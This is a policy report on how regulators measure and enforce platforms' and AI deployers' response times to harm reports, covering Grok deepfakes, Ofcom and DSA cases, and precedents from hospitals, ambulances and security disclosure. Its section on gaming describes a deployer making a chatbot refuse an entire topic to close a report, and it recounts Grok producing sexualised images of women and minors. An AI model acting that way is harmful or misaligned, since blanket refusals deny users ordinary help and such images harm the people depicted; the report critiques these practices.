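The Commission's other cases have less to do with response times. It fined X €120 million in December 2025 over its blue checkmarks, its advertising database and researchers' access to data. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) covers transparency and access to data. In PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*, TikTok's promise about speed was to update its public database of advertisements sooner. The European Commission's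 *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) concerns features such as infinite scroll, and its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* concerns recommendations that draw users into ever more of the same material.

Stanciuc observes that the Commission increasingly prefers to end DSA cases with commitments. This gets changes made without years of litigation, but nobody rules on what the law requires. The Meta settlement, for example, does not establish how many hours "timely" allows.

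### The Grok investigations

Grok is the case in which an AI system's output, users' reports and the company's response are most closely connected. The main public dates in 2026 are:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3 January | Jane Doe reports a picture of herself; X refuses to remove it, then does so on the third day |
| 7 January | Grok is still making sexualised images of women and minors |
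| 8 January | X limits Grok's image features to paying users |
| 9 January | xAI replies to Ofcom, the British communications regulator |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation into X |
| 14 January | X announces a block on editing real people into revealing clothing |
| 15 January | Ofcom welcomes the change but continues its investigation |
| 3 February | Ofcom decides that xAI is outside its jurisdiction in the case |
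| 17 February | Ofcom announces tests of X and Grok from its own accounts |
| 14 October | Ofcom narrows the investigation to illegal content and how X handles reports of it |
| 3 December | The European Commission's investigation is still undecided |

The problem with Grok's sexualised deepfakes began in late 2025. Ofcom contacted X in early January 2026 and opened its case because it was not satisfied with X's first answer, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*. On 7 January, *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes* (Jaruszewski, 2026) reported that Grok was still producing the images. California and the UK's data protection regulator also opened inquiries, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* Techdirt reports that police arrested several people for using Grok to make child abuse images, in some cases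 after X had reported those users.

Ofcom could base its decision on X partly on how quickly the company responded. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) explains that British law requires platforms to minimise the time that the most serious illegal content stays up and to take it down swiftly once they know about it. Platforms must also make reporting easy and act appropriately on complaints. The case still covers all of these duties, along with the duties to assess risks and prevent harm. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

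According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom decided on 3 February that xAI, the company that makes Grok, was outside the scope of its investigation because it had no jurisdiction over the company. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that the British law covers a chatbot only if it lets users interact with each other, works as a search engine or produces pornography. Ofcom can therefore ask how quickly X removed a picture that Grok had posted there, but may have no power to ask another chatbot's developer how quickly it dealt with a report about a private conversation.

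When Ofcom opened its investigation into X, Liz Kendall, the British technology secretary, said that victims would "not accept any delay", according to Roch Valley Radio's *Ofcom investigating X after reports*. Nearly eleven months later, Ofcom has not issued provisional findings. If it does, X will be able to respond before any final decision.

In the EU, the argument is mostly about what X should have done before anyone complained. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, notes that X had published three annual risk reports without mentioning Grok. One of them rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". At least 23,000 such images then spread on X. According to reports that Vergnolle cites, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. She argues that the DSA required X to assess Grok's risks because Grok is either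 part of X or a related system.

If the Commission agrees with her, it could find X in breach without considering how long X took to handle any single report. That emphasis would probably be right, because X could have prevented far more harm by testing the feature before release than by hiring more people to delete its output.

### What a response time would have shown in January

If thousands of women were waiting days for an answer, a published daily or weekly response time would have risen within the first week of January. A high refusal rate would have shown that reports like Doe's were failing.

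The half-yearly median that the DSA requires would have been much less useful. Suppose a platform normally gets 100 reports of deepfakes a day and acts on each in two hours, but for nine days it gets 1,000 a day and takes 72 hours to act on each. Between January and June, it handles 17,200 reports in two hours each and 9,000 in 72 hours each. Its median for the half-year is still two hours, while its 90th percentile is 72 hours. X also had until the end of August to publish its figures for that period, when they could only help people understand what had happened.

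Even a very short response time would not have covered the images that nobody reported. Conger and colleagues estimated that there were 1.8 million sexualised images. If people had reported 10,000 of them and X had removed each within an hour, its response time would have been excellent, but more than 99% of the images would have stayed up.

The number of reports might have been a better warning sign than the time X took to close them. Grok's total image output was about 14 times higher than in the previous nine days, and reports of deepfakes presumably rose steeply too. An outsider who saw daily counts of reports could have noticed the rise even if X had answered every report at once.

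The figure also would not have shown whether the restrictions worked. Citing Reuters, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Grok still made sexualised images when prompted, even when users said the people shown had not consented. Ofcom's testing of Grok from its own accounts is much better suited to finding this out.

### Speed targets for X in Britain

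The clearest example of a regulator using response times comes from a separate dispute with X, over hate speech and terrorist content. In December 2025 Ofcom began checking whether the largest platforms dealt properly with reports of such posts. On 15 May 2026, Ofcom (2026) accepted two targets from X for posts reported through its British form for illegal content:

- an average review time of no more than 24 hours, which X calculates as a mean over three months
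- a review within 48 hours for at least 85% of the reported content

X must send Ofcom its figures every quarter for a year. X and Ofcom negotiated the targets, so Ofcom did not first have to prove that X had broken the law.

The mean reflects very slow cases, unlike the median in the EU's template. If X reviews 85% of posts in two hours, it has to review the rest in about six days on average to keep the mean at 24 hours. But the published terms don't specify how posts that X hasn't yet reviewed count towards the mean. If X may leave them out, it could ignore 15% of reports and still meet both targets.

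Good Law Project's *WIN* (2026) told supporters that X would have to remove at least 85% of reported posts within 48 hours, but X had promised only to review them. A review can end with the post staying up, so X could meet both targets without removing any more posts. In March, Good Law Project and Hope Not Hate had sent Ofcom evidence that X had removed 3.3% of the posts and accounts of known terrorists and banned organisations, and had acted on 4% of posts encouraging extreme violence. The campaigners may have picked unusually clear examples, which would make the low removal rates more worrying, though not typical of everything users report.

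X had met the targets by October, according to The News International. Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation* says that reviews had become quicker but that Ofcom remained concerned about how effectively X took down illegal content. So the targets probably changed X's behaviour, and Ofcom could tell within months that faster reviews weren't enough. To find out whether the quick decisions were right, somebody will have to read a sample of the posts that X left up.

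The targets don't cover intimate images, so the 24-hour average doesn't apply when a woman in Britain reports one that Grok made of her. Such images led to Ofcom's larger investigation.

### The 48-hour rule in the United States

The Take It Down Act's fixed limit should make slow responses easier to penalise. By 20 May 2026, the day after the limit took effect, the FTC had sent warning letters to a dozen websites urging them to comply. The letters can't have been a response to missed deadlines under the new rule, because even requests made on the first day weren't due until 21 May.

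The FTC doesn't seem to have fined or sued a platform over a missed deadline yet. In September it publicised its website for reporting platforms that miss deadlines, first in advice that Hays Post's *FTC* (2026) reprinted and then in an alert on 23 September.

A woman who keeps a copy of her request and a photograph showing the content still up two days later has most of the evidence that a platform was late. The FTC would still have to show that the Act covers the platform and that her request was complete. Unlike a European regulator, it would not have to argue that the review was unreasonably slow.

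One complaint shows that one request went wrong, and a large platform will miss some deadlines by accident. Before seeking a serious penalty, the FTC would probably want to know how often the platform misses deadlines. To find out, it would need the platform's own records, including requests from people who never complained to the government.

### Tesla's late crash reports

In August 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an audit of Tesla for allegedly reporting crashes late. NHTSA requires manufacturers to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance, and Tesla's cars use AI for both. Tesla had submitted numerous reports several months or more after the crashes. The rules in force at the time required most of these reports within one or five days of Tesla receiving notice of the crash.

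Tesla blamed the delays on a data collection problem that it said it had fixed. NHTSA opened an audit to establish the cause and extent of the delays and whether any reports were still missing, but this did not mean it had found a breach.

NHTSA could spot the delay easily because it had the dates of each crash and each report. Proving a breach is harder, since the time limit starts when Tesla receives notice. If a car sends crash data to Tesla's servers but a software fault keeps employees from seeing it for three months, Tesla might argue that it had no notice during that time. But accepting that argument would give a company with bad internal systems more time to report than one with good systems. The same problem would arise if an AI company had a backlog of unread reports.

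Late crash reports do harm because NHTSA uses them to look for dangerous patterns, and a delay may leave a faulty system on the road for longer. However, sending these reports on time would not have answered a driver who complained or repaired the software.

Regulators find it simpler to punish delay when they set the deadline themselves, because nobody needs to argue about when the time began. In a separate audit of how Tesla certified its Cybercab, NHTSA's *Special Order Directed to Tesla, Inc* (2026) required answers by 30 September 2026, with a sworn statement from a responsible officer that they were complete. Failing to answer fully or truthfully can cost up to $27,874 a day, to a maximum of about $139 million. At that rate a month's delay would cost less than $900,000, which is very little for a company of Tesla's size. Falsifying or withholding information can also lead to prison.

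### Why a bad form is easier to prove

A regulator can show that a reporting form is hard to use by opening an account and counting the clicks. The company can't argue that the case was unusually difficult, because every user gets the same form. The remedy is just as easy to check, since anyone in the EU will be able to see in April 2027 whether Meta's form is two clicks away.

Proving that a company responds too slowly is much harder. The regulator has to decide when a report arrived, what counted as closing it, and how much time a careful reviewer would have needed. The DSA's "timely" and the British "swiftly" leave each of these open to argument. The company can also cite a good median response time, and the regulator then needs thousands of individual records to show how slow some responses were.

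Getting those records can also take a long time. In February 2026 Ofcom asked Meta, TikTok and X for detailed figures on their moderation, including how many users had seen harmful content. X called it "the most burdensome" request it had received from any regulator (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta, TikTok and X challenge Ofcom over Online Safety Act data demands*). The three companies challenged the request in the High Court and lost on 30 October, eight months after Ofcom made it (The Straits Times, 2026, *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog*).

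Regulators may also need to set rules before they can bring cases. In the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Ofcom's chair, Ian Cheshire, told MPs that without a code "you cannot measure the response against it", and that enforcement has to come after the code. The measures in Ofcom's codes include reporting processes that are easy to find and moderation teams with enough staff and training. An investigator can check both without deciding how long a response may take.

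The small number of cases about speed is therefore weak evidence that companies respond quickly or that regulators consider delay unimportant. Speed became a specific issue in the Take It Down Act, Tesla's crash reports and X's British targets after someone had specified a number of hours or days in writing. Ofcom now plans a large study of how quickly and effectively platforms deal with hate and terrorist content once they know about it. It has already tested Grok from its own accounts. If it also sends some of the reports in this study itself, it will know when they were sent without relying on the companies.

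## What response-time targets did in other fields

Hospitals, ambulance services and software companies worked to published time limits long before social networks did. Many got faster, and in at least one case the extra speed probably saved lives. Many also gamed their targets, improving the measured figure without improving what it stood for. Researchers often found real improvement and gaming in the same organisations, so evidence of gaming doesn't by itself show that a target failed.

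### Four hours in the emergency department

From 2004, public hospitals in England had to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of their emergency patients within four hours of arrival. The government lowered the target to 95% in November 2010. In 2011/12, a hospital that missed the target in any week was fined about $300 for each patient who had stayed longer than four hours, more than twice what it earned from an average patient. Managers whose hospitals kept missing the target were likely to lose their jobs.

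*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) examined 24.7 million visits between April 2011 and March 2013. The number of patients leaving spiked sharply just before the four-hour mark. Data from a major American hospital showed no such spike.

There were no systematic records from before the target, so the researchers had to estimate how long patients would have stayed without it. They fitted a smooth curve to stays shorter than 180 minutes or longer than 400, where they assumed the target made no difference, and used the curve to fill in the range between. By this estimate, the target cut the stays of patients in that range by 21 minutes, or 8%. Patients who left before the limit only because of the target left 59 minutes sooner on average.

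Doctors also changed their decisions to meet the target. The chance of admission rose by 4.6 percentage points, or 12%, but there was no significant increase in procedures or days in hospital. Many of the extra admissions therefore seem to have been made to end the measured wait, and they helped to raise the cost of treatment by about 5%. Yet deaths within 30 days fell by 0.4 percentage points, or 14%, and deaths within a year fell by about 3%.

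Earlier treatment seems to explain the fall in deaths better than the extra admissions do. Deaths fell most for the diagnoses where waits fell most, although admissions rose no more for those diagnoses than for others. When wards were crowded, hospitals admitted fewer extra patients, but the fall in deaths was no smaller. In a summary for VoxEU, the researchers acknowledge that these comparisons don't prove the cause. A separate study of more than five million English patients is consistent with their explanation. It found one extra death for every 82 patients admitted six to eight hours after arrival, according to HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED*.

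The 14% figure depends on the assumption that staff didn't choose which patients to hurry through according to their chance of survival. Gruber and colleagues tested this and found that the hurried patients had slightly worse medical histories, which would make the true benefit larger. The figure also covers only the effect of the four-hour incentive, not the effect of the staff and computer systems that hospitals had added since 2004 to meet the target.

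Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, studied the target's early years and are more sceptical. The share of patients who stayed longer than four hours fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004, but some hospitals brought in extra staff or cancelled operations while the government was measuring them. Others left patients in ambulances outside until they were confident of seeing them within four hours of letting them in. To meet a separate 12-hour limit on finding an emergency patient a bed, hospitals put trolleys in hallways and called them beds.

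In 2004/05, hospitals reported that 96% of patients left the emergency department within four hours, while only 77% of patients in a survey said they had. Patients may have misremembered or counted from an earlier moment, but the gap is wide. Falsified times were probably not the main reason for the later spike in stays ending just before four hours. Gruber and colleagues checked the last digit of each recorded stay, which should be spread evenly if the times are accurate, and estimated that hospitals had miscoded less than 1% of stays.

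A target can also harm people whose cases it doesn't cover. Bevan and Hood describe a hospital that met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result.

The four-hour target probably helped because waiting was itself dangerous, and because a hospital had to do something with each patient to meet it. Even a patient admitted only to meet the limit ended up in a ward with nurses. An AI deployer can close a report by changing one field in a database, so a similar target would put less pressure on it to do anything useful.

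### Eight minutes for an ambulance

England and Wales set their ambulance services the same target but enforced it differently, so comparing them helps show what enforcement added. By 2001, ambulances were to reach 75% of category A calls, those that might be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. From 2002, the English government included the result in annual star ratings. Newspapers reported which services received no stars, and the chief executives of those services risked losing their jobs. The Welsh government published response times without a ranking. When the Welsh service kept missing the target, the government lowered it to 65% in 2004 and 60% in 2005.

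In 2000–01, 3 of 32 English ambulance services met the target for reaching the most urgent calls within eight minutes. In 2004–05, 26 of 31 did (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009, *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*). Wales still reached fewer than 60% of these calls within eight minutes. English services had no target for less urgent calls, and the share they reached within eight minutes barely improved.

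Bevan and Hamblin attribute the difference to the threat to English managers' reputations. They also cite an experiment on 24 hospitals in Wisconsin, in which researchers published quality ratings for some hospitals, sent them privately to the managers of others, and gave a third group nothing. Hospitals with public ratings made significantly greater efforts to improve than the other two groups, though patients didn't move to the better ones. This is some of the best evidence for publishing performance figures instead of only collecting them. It also suggests that a deployer might try to improve a bad published response time even if it lost no customers.

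The ambulance comparison is harder to interpret than the experiment because the Welsh service had old vehicles and inflexible shifts, and English chief executives feared for their jobs as well as their reputations. The researchers who ran the Wisconsin experiment also think a rating works best when it ranks organisations, so that the public can easily see who is doing badly. But platforms calculate the response times they publish under the DSA too differently for a fair ranking.

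Some English services also altered their records. Inspectors plotted how many calls each service had reached at each response time. In honest records, the number falls unevenly as times get longer, with no sudden change at eight minutes. In about a third of services, it dropped suddenly just after eight minutes because staff had changed slightly late times to put them within the limit. To test whether a drop could be chance, the inspectors used the calls reached between 7:01 and 8:00 to predict the number between 8:01 and 9:00. In most of the services with a significant drop, the actual number was outside the range of plausible predictions. One service had a spike at every whole minute because staff rounded the times they recorded, not because of gaming.

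Other methods were harder to detect. Services decided for themselves which calls were category A, and the share ranged from under 10% of emergency calls to over 50%. An audit reported in 2006 found that six of 31 services had recorded times inaccurately. Some started the clock late, and others changed a call's urgency afterwards to fit the response time. Control room staff at the Wiltshire service changed nearly 600 category A times between April 2005 and July 2006, up to three years after inspectors had named the service as one of the worst offenders.

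The inspectors estimated that altering recorded times had improved a service's result by at most 6%, compared with total improvements of up to 20%. So ambulances probably did arrive sooner. But the estimate covers only altered times, not calls that a service had put in a more convenient category or started timing late.

The target also treated eight minutes as a sharp cutoff, which has no medical basis. Bevan and Hamblin cite a Scottish study of cardiac arrest patients reached by ambulance within 14 minutes. About 6% survived, and the study estimated that 8% would have if help had come within eight minutes, and 10% if it had come within five. Taking 8.01 minutes instead of 7.99 makes almost no difference to the patient, but ambulance staff felt that the slower response counted as a failure even if the patient lived.

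The health service later changed the system so that the clock for the most urgent calls stopped only when the right vehicle arrived. Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service* explains that this removed the reason to send the nearest vehicle just to stop the clock. Before the change, patients not in immediate need had no target and sometimes waited several hours.

### Complaints about banks and reports about devices

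A time limit for answering complaints is much easier to meet if any answer counts. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has generally expected banks to respond to complaints within 15 days, or to give a final response within 60. A bank that responds in ten days meets the limit whether it refunds a disputed fee or explains why it won't. Companies have met the limit for nearly all complaints, so the on-time rate does little to show which of them resolve problems. The bureau's public database also records how each complaint ended, for example with an explanation or with money, which is more informative.

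American makers of medical devices have done much worse against a 30-day limit. They must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when they learn that a device may have caused a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned. Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025), in *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, compared the date on which makers said they had learned of each event with the date on which the FDA received the report. They covered 4.4 million reports from September 2019 to December 2022, as summarised in BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*:

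| When the report arrived | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71% |
| After 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| After more than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because dates were missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

The share of reports on time is 71% if those in the last row count as late and 84% if an analyst leaves them out. BMJ Group's headline figure of over 1.2 million late reports must include them, since only about 600,000 were demonstrably late. A company with missing dates can therefore look much better or much worse than it is, depending on how an analyst treats those reports.

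Most of the late reports missed the limit by at least five months. Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of them, so an industry average would poorly describe most companies. Among reports with valid dates, 22.4% of those about high-risk devices were late, compared with 6.9% of those about low-risk devices.

Everhart and colleagues couldn't tell why makers reported late. Quoted in HealthDay's *Makers Drag Feet Reporting Medical Device Side Effects* (2025), they suggest that some makers may knowingly withhold safety information and that others may need time to verify what happened. The second explanation could also account for the difference between high-risk and low-risk devices, if serious events take longer to investigate. The true delays may be longer, because makers supply the date they became aware of an event. The study also couldn't measure how many patients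 the delays harmed. MedTech Dive gives the example of Philips, which accumulated thousands of reports before it notified the FDA and recalled more than 15 million breathing machines in 2021.

Manufacturers faced very little pressure to meet this legal deadline. Everhart and colleagues recommend that the FDA send warning letters and then take further action, because manufacturers may otherwise conclude that it tolerates lateness. The English ambulance services, by contrast, were under strong pressure to meet their target, with little checking of the records.

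### Ninety days to repair a flaw

Google's Project Zero looks for security flaws in software, including Google's own, and gives the maker 90 days to release a fix. If the maker misses the deadline, the team publishes the details of the flaw. It may allow another 14 days if a fix is nearly ready, but the deadline is seven days if attackers are already using the flaw.

For more than a decade before Project Zero began, its researchers let companies choose the publication date for flaws, and many repairs took over six months. Between February 2015 and July 2025, companies repaired 96.9% of 1,927 flaws within the deadline or its 14-day extension, according to Google Project Zero (2019). The team published the other 60 without a repair.

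Schoen (2022), a member of the team, compared average repair times by year:

| Who made the software | Flaws in 2019 | Average days to repair | Flaws in 2021 | Average days to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 61 | 71 | 11 | 64 |
| Microsoft | 46 | 85 | 16 | 76 |
| Google | 26 | 49 | 17 | 53 |
| Linux | 12 | 32 | 5 | 15 |
| Others | 54 | 63 | 14 | 29 |
| All | 199 | 67 | 63 | 52 |

The 2021 average would have been 53 days if each row had kept its 2019 share of the flaws, so the overall improvement doesn't come from reporting more flaws to faster companies. But about two-thirds of it comes from the "others", a changing collection of dozens of companies and projects, and Schoen warns that the team may have been examining different products. The change was modest for the large companies, and Google got slightly slower. The deadline had been in place for years by 2019, so we can't tell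 from the table what effect introducing it had.

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) tested the effect of publicity more directly in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*. They estimated that disclosure made companies 137% more likely to release a patch, and that disclosing a flaw at once brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. The Shape of Code (2016) plotted the researchers' released data on flaws from 2001 to 2003 and questioned whether it supports the popular belief that publicity speeds up patches. A simple plot is weaker evidence than a careful statistical model because it doesn't adjust for differences between publicised and privately reported flaws, but the size of the effect is still uncertain.

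Project Zero acknowledges that some companies put its reports ahead of those without a deadline, so its figures probably overstate how quickly companies respond to an unknown researcher. If a company says it won't fix a flaw, Project Zero publishes the details. According to Project Zero, this has made companies assess its reports more carefully.

Speed can also reduce quality. Several companies' first repairs were incomplete or introduced another flaw. Sophos' *Google's Project Zero highlights patch quality with policy tweak* reports that Project Zero, with 97.7% of repairs arriving on time, began to focus on the quality of repairs as well as their speed.

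A repair also doesn't protect users until they receive it. For WebKit, the software inside Apple's Safari browser, developers took an average of 12 days to publish a repair in the source code and another 61 to release it to users. During those 61 days, attackers could read the repair and work out the flaw. The 90-day limit sensibly covers both stages. If a deployer measured its response time only until its engineers finished a new filter, rather than until the filter reached users, it might leave out most of the delay.

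The 90-day disclosure deadline for security flaws may now be far too long. The security expert Himanshu Anand argues in The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* that language models have undermined the assumptions behind it, including that whoever finds a flaw is probably the only one who knows about it.

Project Zero's deadline puts pressure on companies because its researchers keep their own record of when they sent a report and can publish the details themselves if the deadline passes. A person in Jane Doe's position also has a record of when she reported, but she has no similar way to penalize X. If X ignored her for 90 days, publishing the details would draw more attention to the picture.

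### Did German deadlines make platforms delete too much?

Germany's NetzDG is the closest precedent for a deadline on harmful content. According to a study for the Council of Europe, it required large social networks to remove manifestly illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint and other illegal posts "generally" within seven days. The justice ministry had cited tests in which researchers reported 200 posts to each company. YouTube removed 82% of them within 24 hours, Facebook 31% and Twitter none, according to the Counter Extremism Project, a group that campaigns against extremism.

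Critics feared that companies would delete lawful posts to be safe. HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, notes that the critics focused on the short deadlines because judging whether a post is legal often requires understanding its context, which takes time.

Their argument can be put as a simple calculation. Suppose a platform thinks there is a probability *p* that a post is illegal. Leaving up an illegal post costs it *F* in expected fines, and deleting a lawful one costs it *C*, perhaps an annoyed user. Deleting is cheaper when *pF* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means when

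*p* > *C*/(*C* + *F*).

If *F* is nine times *C*, the platform does best to delete any post with more than a 10% chance of being illegal. The deadline matters because it limits how much the platform can find out about each post. Suppose that, after a quick look, each of 100 posts seems to have a 20% chance of being illegal. The platform deletes them all, including about 80 lawful ones. With a week to investigate, it might have identified most of those 80 and kept them.

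Defenders of the law can reply that *F* was much smaller than the €50 million maximum fine suggests. The Future of Free Speech (2023), a research group, explains that authorities could punish only a systematic failure to remove illegal posts, so one honest mistake wouldn't lead to a fine. The law also allowed more than seven days when a post's legality depended on disputed facts.

The companies' own reports seem to support the defenders. Counter Extremism Project's *Germany's NetzDG* found that removal rates among the three big platforms ranged from 10.8% of complaints at Twitter to 21.2% at Facebook, and concluded that the law had not led companies to delete posts first and review them later. *Germany removal of online hate speech in numbers* (Gollatz, Riedl and Pohlmann, 2018) reports that members of the governing parties also saw no sign of excessive deletion. A Google spokesperson disagreed,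 as did the head of Reporters Without Borders in Germany, who wanted an independent body to check for wrongly deleted posts.

He had a point, because a low removal rate shows that a company refuses most complaints, but not that its removals are correct. If Twitter received 1,000 complaints and removed 108 posts, only 50 of which were illegal, more than half of its removals would have been mistakes, but its removal rate would still be 10.8%. The rate also leaves out any lawful posts that companies deleted without a complaint under the law because the law had made them more cautious.

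A later study of social media comments in Germany, France and Sweden found that most of the deleted ones were legal, its researchers wrote in *Most comments deleted from social media platforms in Germany, France and Sweden* (Tech Policy Press). The share of comments deleted was 4.53% in Germany, 3.18% in France and 0.83% in Sweden, according to the libertarian magazine Reason (2024). The German figure is what critics would expect, but France's is much closer to it than to Sweden's, even though France's constitutional judges had struck down a similar 24-hour rule in 2020. The people who run a page can also delete comments, and the researchers list platforms' own stricter rules and media pressure as other possible causes.

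NetzDG therefore didn't produce the mass deletion that its strongest critics predicted. A smaller bias towards deletion is quite possible, and removal rates can't rule it out. Checking for one would require reading a sample of the deleted posts and comparing them with what the same companies deleted before the law, or in similar countries without such a law.

There is less evidence that the deadlines achieved their purpose. The Counter Extremism Project was unsure whether the law had reduced hate speech. *New School Speech Regulation and Online Hate* argues that faster deletion doesn't address other causes of online hate, such as recommendation systems that promote hateful posts.

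### How an AI deployer could improve its figure without improving

A deployer under pressure to report short response times would have most of the same opportunities to distort its figures as hospitals and platforms had, and some additional ones. The table gives the closest precedent for each, though not everyone who did these things was trying to cheat.

| What the deployer does | Closest precedent | Trace in the data |
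|---|---|---|
| Closes reports automatically | Hospital admissions that stopped the clock without adding treatment | Many closures within seconds or just before the limit; people report the same problem again |
| Starts the clock late | Ambulance services that delayed the start; hospitals that kept patients in ambulances | Senders' records show earlier times than the company's |
| Splits or merges reports | None in these fields | A sudden change in the number of reports per person or per problem |
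| Reclassifies severity | Ambulance calls that staff recategorised after the job | Labels changed after the limit had passed; fewer severe reports |
| Handles easy cases first | No exact one; the eye clinic that put off follow-up patients is close | The median falls while the oldest open reports get older |
| Hides the reporting form | Facebook under NetzDG | Fewer reports, with no fall in the harm that outsiders find |
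| Makes the model refuse a whole topic | No exact one; surgeons avoiding high-risk patients is similar | More refusals of harmless questions after a report |
| Bans a user and leaves the fault | None in these fields | Other accounts can still produce the same fault |

Software can correctly dismiss spam in a second, so automatic closure doesn't always mean the deployer is gaming the target. The number of people who report again is a better sign of trouble than how fast reports are closed, but the deployer can hide that number by rejecting repeat reports as duplicates.

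When the response clock starts late, the delay is hard to see in the company's own records. If an email sits in a general inbox for six days before someone copies it into the reporting system, and staff answer it the next day, the records show a one-day response.

Splitting a complaint that needs several actions into separate tasks can lower the median response time. Suppose 100 people report a fault that takes ten days to repair. If the deployer records each complaint as three tasks (replying, checking the user's account and repairing the fault), and the first two take less than an hour each, the median falls from ten days to under an hour. Merging reports can also lower the median. If 400 people report one picture that stays up for three days, and staff close 300 other reports in an hour each, the median is three days. Merging the 400 into one report lowers it to an hour. There are good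 reasons to merge duplicates, so the sign of manipulation to look for is a change in method that improves the figure.

Lowering the severity rating of a few late reports can also raise a deployer's success rate considerably. Suppose a deployer receives 100 severe reports and answers 70 of them within its 24-hour limit. If it then relabels 20 of the late ones as ordinary, its success rate rises from 70% to 87.5%. Reviewers sometimes learn that a report was less serious than it looked, but honest corrections should be about as common among reports answered on time.

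A deployer can improve its median response time by taking easy cases first and leaving difficult ones to wait. It could also prioritise reports from known researchers and auditors, as some software companies did with Project Zero's, and outside tests would then overstate the service that ordinary users get.

When people can't find the reporting form, their complaints never enter the figures. Facebook was fined because its NetzDG form was too hard to find, and Meta's long reporting process in the EU had a similar effect to hiding the form. Bevan and Hood give the example of English family doctors, who had a target of seeing patients within 48 hours. Many practices reportedly stopped booking appointments more than 48 hours ahead, so nobody with an appointment could wait longer. A deployer could likewise stop accepting reports when its queue was full. A fall in reports can also mean that the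 product has become safer, so outsiders need another measure of harm to tell the difference.

Blanket refusals are particular to AI. If someone reports that a chatbot gave a dangerous dose of a medicine, the deployer can make the model refuse every question about medicines and close the report within the hour. That may be right for a day or two while engineers work on a proper repair, but if the refusal becomes permanent, people with ordinary questions lose a useful service, and the response time doesn't measure that loss. The nearest precedent, which is anecdotal, comes from surgery. After authorities published death rates for individual surgeons' patients, some surgeons seem to have become reluctant to operate on high-risk patients, who often had the most to gain.

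Banning a user is the right response when the user is the problem, though the user may open another account, as in the Tumbler Ridge case. But if the fault is in the model, a ban closes the report and leaves everyone else exposed to the same fault. If a deployer closes nearly all its reports about a fault with bans, and people with new accounts keep reporting it, the deployer has probably not repaired the model.

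## How the figure could be defined and audited

In other fields, people gamed response times mostly by exploiting gaps in the definition, for example by starting the clock late or recategorizing a case afterwards. A deployer's time-to-action figure would need a definition that closes those gaps, and outsiders would need a way to check that the deployer followed it.

### A specification a deployer could follow

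No organisation seems to have published a complete definition of time-to-action for AI deployers, so the one below is a synthesis. The last column lists the law or proposal behind each item, or "synthesis" if the item doesn't come from any one published source.

| Item | Rule | Gaming it hinders | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports that count | Every message about harm or a flaw, even if the sender used the wrong form or broke bounty rules | Leaving out awkward reports | Adapted from Longpre, Klyman and colleagues |
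| Start | First receipt through any channel | Starting the clock late | Synthesis |
| Stop | A change that ends the exposure, or a refusal with reasons; either way, the sender hears the outcome | Automatic closure; banning a user and leaving the fault | Adapted from the DSA and Project Zero |
| Severity | Three classes, fixed on receipt by what the sender alleges | Relabelling late reports | Adapted from the European Commission's template |
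| Delays | Median, 90th and 99th percentile for each class, counting open reports | Taking easy cases first | Synthesis |
| Still open | Share open after 1, 7, 30 and 90 days | Abandoning difficult reports | Synthesis |
| Reversals | Share of refusals and removals overturned on appeal | Fast decisions that are wrong | Adapted from DSA transparency reports |
| Repeat reports | Share of closed problems that someone reports again within 30 days | Closing reports without a repair | Synthesis |
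| Volume | Reports, and distinct problems, per million users | Hiding the form; splitting or merging reports | Synthesis |

Under the starting rule, an email to the press office counts from the minute it arrives, even if someone logs it later. Complaints typed into a chatbot are harder to handle, because users often tell chatbots that an answer is wrong. The chatbot could offer to file a report, and the clock would start when the user accepts.

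The kind of harm determines when the response time ends. For a picture, it ends when the deployer has removed the picture from everywhere under its control; blocking it in one country is not enough. For a fault in a model, it ends when the repair has reached users and passed a test that repeats the original question in different words. For a threat to someone's life, it ends when the deployer alerts the emergency services or records why it decided not to.

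Suppose a mother reports on 1 March that a chatbot gave her son dangerous advice about a medicine. The company sends an automatic reply that day, adds a temporary filter on 3 March, and releases a tested repair on 12 March. Its time-to-action is 11 days. The company should also publish the two days it took to limit the harm, because otherwise it would have little reason to add the filter. If other people report the same advice in late March, the problem counts as a repeat.

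The three classes of report could be threats to life, other serious harm (such as intimate images or dangerous advice), and everything else. Reviewers could correct a wrong label, but the published figures would count the report in its original class and include the number of labels reviewers had changed.

Estimating a high percentile reliably requires many reports. With 100 reports, there is a 37% chance that no response was slower than the true 99th percentile, and it takes about 300 reports to reduce that chance to 5%. A deployer with fewer reports in a class could list every delay instead of giving a percentile.

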